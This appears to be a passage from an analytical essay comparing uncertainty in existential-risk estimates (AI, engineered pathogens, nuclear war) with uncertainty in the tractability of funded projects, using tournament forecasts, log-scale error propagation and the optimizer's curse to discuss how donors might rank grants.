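The largest set of forecasts comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and defined human extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

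| | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential risk over 100 years | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2008 conference, extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Tournament's domain experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Highest divided by lowest | 26 | 300 | 14 |

Individual estimates range further in both directions. Aird lists one researcher who put existential risk from AI at 50%. Aird also lists James Fodor, a critic of Ord, who put the risk from one route to AI disaster at 0.05% and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. Grilo estimates the risk of nuclear extinction at about 0.00000006% per century. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose figure was about 10%, said of his own numbers, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

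Even copying the estimates can introduce errors. Aird's database gives a 2015 report's figure for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, while a comparison table by Bridget Williams gives 0.01% for biological risk, apparently from the same report.

The experts' pathogen figure has the weakest support of those in the table. The organisers asked about extinction from pathogens in separate surveys because discussing it in the main tournament might have given somebody dangerous ideas. Fourteen biological risk experts took part, including eight graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey. The experts put the risk of extinction from all pathogens at 1.01%, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Williams reports that the two groups still gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. She suggests that one or both groups may not have connected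 their overall estimate with their estimates of the events that could cause extinction.

Forecasts of nuclear war show a similar pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the experts' median probability was only twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity (8% against 4%), but more than seven times theirs for extinction. Dividing the medians suggests that experts gave such a catastrophe about a 7% chance of ending in extinction, and superforecasters about 2%. Forecasters disagreed particularly about nuclear winter. For these two causes, much of the uncertainty about the risk concerns how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction.

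Newer forecasts mostly cover smaller disasters, so they don't settle that question. In the 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics by Williams and colleagues, generalist forecasters and experts gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when a laboratory trial tested some related predictions, the median forecaster had overestimated how much AI would help novices (27% against a measured 5%), and superforecasters came closer than experts. That is a modest reason to give the lower pathogen estimates more weight, though superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years.

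Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" about how a nuclear crisis would escalate. The recent estimates of existential risk itself are individual opinions, such as Snyder-Beattie's 1% to 3% for biological extinction and the 40% chance of AI takeover used in the 2026 unit.

The wording of a question may affect estimates as much as who answers it. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader pointed out that members of the public gave estimates six orders of magnitude lower when the survey asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, who already had views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The reader replied that even a thousandfold effect would completely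 change the results.

### How uncertainties combine when inputs multiply

Comparing the uncertainty of risk with that of tractability needs a common measure. For each input, take the high end of its range divided by the low end, and find the logarithm. If the inputs are independent and roughly log-normal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), the squares add up:

(log W)² = (log w₁)² + (log w₂)² + …

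Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the ratios for the separate inputs, and W is the ratio for the result. Division works the same way as multiplication. If one input spans a factor of 100 and another a factor of 10, the base-10 logarithms are 2 and 1, their squares add up to 5, and the result spans a factor of about 170. The second input widens the range by a factor of only about 1.7, and the widest input usually contributes most of the uncertainty. The q^√n rule from the 2026 unit is the special case in which every input is equally uncertain.

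The next table applies the rule to Sempere's model, which divides the cost of the AI safety field by the risk it has removed.

| Input | Range | High ÷ low | Square of the logarithm | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed so far | 0.01%–2% | 200 | 5.29 | 67% |
| People in the field | 300–10,000 | 33 | 2.32 | 30% |
| Years worked | 3–7 | 2.3 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Yearly cost per person | $70,000–$150,000 | 2.1 | 0.11 | 1% |
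| Result | | about 640 | 7.86 | 100% |

Sempere's simulation gave a ratio of nearly 700, close to the hand calculation. Accurate payroll data for the whole field would barely reduce the ratio. If the last two inputs were known exactly, it would still be about 570.

Sempere writes that multiplying many wide distributions "will often produce narrower distributions". That can't be right for independent inputs, because their variances add on a log scale, so the result is always at least as uncertain as the widest input. He may have been comparing the result with the range if every input took its extreme value at once. That ratio would be 200 × 33 × 2.3 × 2.1, or about 33,000, and the true result is much narrower because errors partly cancel.

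The model has no separate input for the size of the risk, but the risk removed equals the total risk multiplied by the share of it that the field has removed. Sempere elsewhere puts total existential risk at 7% to 30%, a factor of 4.3. The squared logarithm of that factor is 0.40, about 5% of the uncertainty in the result. If the risk and the share are independent, the share accounts for the remaining 4.89 of the squared logarithm for the risk removed, so it spans a factor of about 160, from under 0.1% of the risk to about 12%. Tractability, counting both that share and the cost, accounts for the other 95% of the uncertainty in the result.

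In Sempere's estimates, tractability is far more uncertain than the level of existential risk. Knowing that level exactly would narrow his range only from about 640-fold to about 540-fold.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

For pandemics, the uncertainty about tractability and the uncertainty about risk are closer in size. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest risk figure is 12,500 times smaller than their highest, but this overstates the uncertainty because some of the figures cover only part of the danger. Adding their estimates for accidents and misuse in pathogen research, for terrorism and for war gives roughly 0.02% to 0.03% per century, about 75 to 100 times lower than the survey's 2%. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a similar factor.

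An 84-fold range has a squared logarithm of 3.7. The bunker's cost alone spanned a factor of 100, which contributes 4.0. Its effect is also uncertain, and if it might remove anything from 5% to 50% of the risk, that would add 1.0. Tractability would then account for a little under three fifths of the total of 8.7.

The $250 billion health programme has no published range for its effect, so whether its tractability is more uncertain than the risk depends on the range assumed. If the programme could remove anywhere from 0.1% of the risk to the 20% that the World Bank expected for ordinary pandemics, tractability would again account for about three fifths of the uncertainty. With a narrower range of 0.5% to 5%, the risk would account for nearly four fifths.

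For nuclear extinction, by contrast, the risk is more uncertain than tractability. Grilo's estimate of the risk is about one ten-millionth of the tournament experts' estimate, and the squared base-10 logarithm of that ratio is 49. Even if estimates of a project's tractability spanned a factor of 1,000, they would add only 9, or about 15% of the total.

The reversal doesn't depend entirely on Grilo. In the resilient foods model, the survey estimate was that a full-scale war would destroy 42% of humanity's potential, while Ord's estimate implies about 0.2%. That 210-fold gap contributes 5.4. The programme's cost, the share of the loss it would prevent and the years it stays useful together contribute only 1.0, even allowing for the possibility that AI makes the programme obsolete in ten years.

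But the inputs for the programme's effect probably look more certain than they are. The two versions of the model nearly agree on the share of the loss prevented, but much of that agreement comes from estimates by people connected with the research. Sempere points out that ALLFED's work would help in a crisis only if somebody listened to its advice and somebody else acted on it. If the share prevented could be as low as 0.1%, tractability would contribute about 7 to the uncertainty, more than the damage from the war.

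A logarithmic scale also makes very low estimates look more important than they are for a donor who cares about the average outcome. Grilo's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, 0.00000006%, is about a million times lower than the superforecasters' estimate of 0.074%, a gap of six orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale. But a donor who thinks the two are equally likely to be right would use their average, 0.037%, which is only half the superforecasters' estimate.

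The average depends much more on how high an input could go. Risk can't exceed 100%, so Sempere's middle figure of 14.5% could be too low by a factor of seven at most. The middle estimate for the share of the risk that the AI safety field has removed is about 1%, which could be too low by a factor of up to 100. For a cause that already looks dangerous, tractability could therefore be underestimated by much more than risk. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is only 0.1%, so in that case both inputs could be far too low.

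### One person's range against a crowd's

Sempere's range of 7% to 30% for AI risk reflects one person's uncertainty, which is usually narrower than the disagreement between people shown in the tables of risk estimates. Replacing his range with the 26-fold gap between Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates raises the risk's share of the uncertainty in his AI model from 5% to about 21%.

Individual forecasters differ even more than the medians do. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that the tournament's geometric mean for extinction from AI was about 5 in 100,000 a year, while the 5th percentile was about 1 in 100 million, some 4,500 times lower. Both figures exclude people who answered zero. The gap covers only the lower half of the forecasts, yet its squared base-10 logarithm is 13, more than the total for Sempere's whole model. Someone who treats all these forecasters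 as equally credible should conclude that the risk is more uncertain than tractability, even for AI.

A reader of the tournament results made the opposite mistake. He thought the published 95% intervals for total extinction risk looked narrow, because their upper ends were only two to five times their lower ends. Another reader explained that the intervals describe uncertainty about the group's median and are a poor guide to how unsure each forecaster was.

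However, it isn't fair to compare many people's disagreement about risk with one person's uncertainty about tractability. The study of nuclear policies by Williams and colleagues allows a better comparison, because the same experts and superforecasters estimated both. The middle half of the experts' risk estimates spanned a factor of 18.5. The same experts thought all six policies together would cut the risk by between 31% and 80%, a factor of only 2.6. The risk accounts for about nine tenths of the combined uncertainty.

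A donor can only make governments more likely to adopt a policy, so the effect of a $500 million campaign depends on how likely they are to adopt it anyway, by what proportion the money raises that chance, and how much the policy then cuts the risk. For the crisis network, the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 5% to 30%, 10% to 80%, and 10% to 51%, respectively. Combining the three ranges by the same rule gives a 24-fold spread in the campaign's estimated effect.

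| Policy and group | Spread in the risk | Spread in what the money achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis network, experts | 18.5 | 24 |
| Crisis network, superforecasters | 15 | 31 |
| Failsafe reviews, experts | 18.5 | 15 |
| Failsafe reviews, superforecasters | 15 | 42 |

Tractability is more uncertain than the risk in three of the four rows, but by much less than in Sempere's model. The calculation treats the three parts as independent and covers a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. An estimate of existential risk would also have to include the chance that such a catastrophe leads to permanent ruin. That chance is very uncertain, and because it is part of the risk, including it would probably make the risk more uncertain than tractability.

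### When high risk goes with low tractability

The rule for adding squares fails if people who see a high risk also tend to think that money removes little of it. Someone who puts AI risk at 40% may think alignment is very hard, and that money does less to solve hard problems. Someone who puts it at 5% may expect ordinary research to fix most of what could go wrong. Errors and disagreements about the two inputs would then cancel when the inputs are multiplied.

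Three estimates for AI safety fit this pattern closely.

| Estimate | Risk | Share removed per $1 billion | bp per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods paper | 5% | 3.4% | 17 |
| Sempere's inputs, by hand | 14.5% | 1.2% | 17 |
| Nonprofits, on the 2026 unit | 40% | 0.3% | 12 |

The risk varies by a factor of 8 and the share by a factor of 11, but their product varies by a factor of only 1.4. Three estimates are too few to prove much, especially since one is an average, the other two are marginal, and Sempere's risk covers every cause. Part of the pattern is also an artefact, because Sempere guessed the absolute reduction directly and the share in the table is that guess divided by the risk. If he had used a higher risk with the same guess, the share would have been lower.

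The nuclear study allows a check on this, because the absolute reduction in risk can also be calculated from participants' answers. If risk and effectiveness were independent, the middle half of the experts' estimates of that reduction should have spanned a factor of about 21 for the six policies together. They spanned a factor of 28, from 0.18 to 5 percentage points. For superforecasters, independence predicts a factor of 19, and their estimates spanned 17. The experts who feared nuclear war more don't seem to have thought the policies less effective. They may even have thought them slightly more effective, though quartiles are a crude way to detect this. The tendency for higher estimates of risk to be offset by lower estimates of effectiveness may be specific to AI, where the reason for thinking the danger large (nobody knows how to control such a system) is also a reason to doubt that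 money will help. In nuclear work, a problem that makes war more likely can be easy to fix, such as a shortage of telephone lines between nuclear powers.

Disagreements about risk can also cancel out when causes are compared. People in the tournament who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. The experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times theirs for nuclear war, so the two groups nearly agreed on the ratio between the causes. Both put the risk from AI at a little over five times the risk from nuclear war. A donor choosing between AI and nuclear work therefore hardly needs to decide which group to trust, although Ord's figures would make AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war.

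Pathogens are an exception to this pattern. The experts judged extinction from AI to be 3 times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, while the superforecasters judged it to be 38 times as likely. A donor comparing AI with biosecurity can therefore rank them differently depending on which group's forecasts they use.

### Money that might do harm

All of these calculations use logarithms, so they can't include estimates that are zero or negative. The effect of a grant can be negative, although a risk can't. In the nuclear study, 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the US president's sole authority to launch would make a catastrophe more likely, because it might slow the response to an attack and weaken deterrence. Between 35% and 42% of each group thought a treaty to stop making material for bombs would do nothing. The calculations have to leave out these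 answers, which makes tractability look more certain than it is. They also make the risk look more certain than it is, by leaving out any estimate of zero.

The possibility that a project does harm makes its expected benefit harder to estimate than the possibility that it does nothing. If a project has a probability p of reducing the risk by some amount and otherwise raises it by the same amount, the expected reduction is that amount multiplied by 2p − 1. This is a fifth of the amount when p is 60%, but only a fiftieth when p is 51%. A donor who isn't sure whether p is 51% or 60% is therefore uncertain about the expected reduction by a factor of ten from this alone. A donor who thinks p might be 45% doesn't know whether to give at all, because the project would then raise the risk on average.

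The best reason for calling tractability the more uncertain input seems to be that people who have studied AI safety closely still disagree about whether some of the work has made AI more dangerous. Even people who put AI risk at 0.4% and 40% agree that lowering it would be good. Sempere's model leaves out the possibility that the work increases risk, so his 640-fold range is too narrow.

### The optimizer's curse

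The more uncertain the estimates are, the more the optimizer's curse misleads donors who fund the projects with the highest ones. If ten projects are equally good, and each has an estimate as uncertain as Sempere's, with a 90% chance of falling within a 640-fold range around the truth, the highest estimate will typically be about 20 times too high, even though that project is no better than the others.

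Real projects do differ, which makes a high estimate partly believable. If projects' true values and the errors in their estimates are both log-normal, the best guess at how far a project stands above a typical one is:

true advantage ≈ (estimated advantage)^k, where k = (log v)² ÷ [(log v)² + (log e)²]

In this formula, v is the range of the projects' true values (high divided by low) and e is the range of the errors. Kwa thinks most problems fall within a 100-fold range of tractability. If projects vary that much and the errors span a factor of 640, k is 4 ÷ (4 + 7.86), or about 0.34. A project that looks 100 times as good as a typical one is then probably about 5 times as good. If the errors spanned only a factor of 10, k would be 0.8 and the same project would be about 40 times as good.

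A donor who compares uncertain estimates with well-supported ones will be drawn to the uncertain ones. For example, the survey version of the resilient foods model has a thousandfold range, and its upper end is the highest figure in the first table. A donor should discount such an estimate more than one with a narrow, believable range. But this approach gives overconfident estimates the smallest discount, because their ranges are too narrow.

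For a donor choosing among AI safety projects, uncertainty about tractability matters more than uncertainty about the risk, even if the risk is the more uncertain of the two. Every project addresses the same AI risk, so if the donor overestimates it by a factor of ten, all the projects look ten times too good and their order doesn't change. Errors about tractability differ from project to project, so they can change the order. The size of the risk does matter when the donor compares AI with another cause or considers funding work outside existential risk.

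### What a rough number is still good for

One reply is that people use numbers whether they write them down or not, and that vague words hide bigger errors than explicit numbers do. Williams and colleagues cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. US military chiefs put its chance of success at 30% but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were favourable. In a 2018 survey, readers interpreted "a real possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%.

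Asking for numbers also exposes contradictions that would go unnoticed if a survey asked only whether an event was "worrying". In the nuclear study, some participants said they would lower their estimate of a catastrophe whether or not a certain event happened. Those answers can't both be right, because the original estimate has to lie between the two revised ones. The researchers dropped fewer than 5% of all forecasts for incoherence, but 50 of the 151 participants had at least one dropped.

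The Carnegie Endowment makes a similar case for forecasting nuclear escalation. The forecasts varied enormously, but they helped to show what people disagreed about, including which paths to escalation are most likely and whether anyone could control a war after the first nuclear weapon is used. The squared logarithms can similarly show which evidence would most improve a grant estimate. For Sempere's estimate, a better headcount of AI safety workers would help more than a better salary survey, but evidence about what the field has achieved would help most.

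It is unclear whether anyone uses the numbers this way. A reader commenting on *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* wanted real examples and said they had never seen a rough calculation that justified an actual existential risk grant.

Rough estimates are most useful for rejecting projects, which is what Sempere designed his highest threshold to do. A 640-fold range means an estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 25 in either direction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's health programme costs about $5 trillion per basis point if its only benefit is to prevent extinction from natural pandemics. Even if the true cost is 25 times lower, it is still $200 billion, above both the $3.2 billion limit for a civilisation-wide effort and the $22 billion limit that applies if existential risk is 14.5%. A donor therefore doesn't need a better estimate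 to reject the programme for that purpose. The government package is estimated at $8 billion to $40 billion per basis point, but its true cost could be as low as $320 million or as high as $1 trillion, so a donor can't reject it on an estimate this rough.
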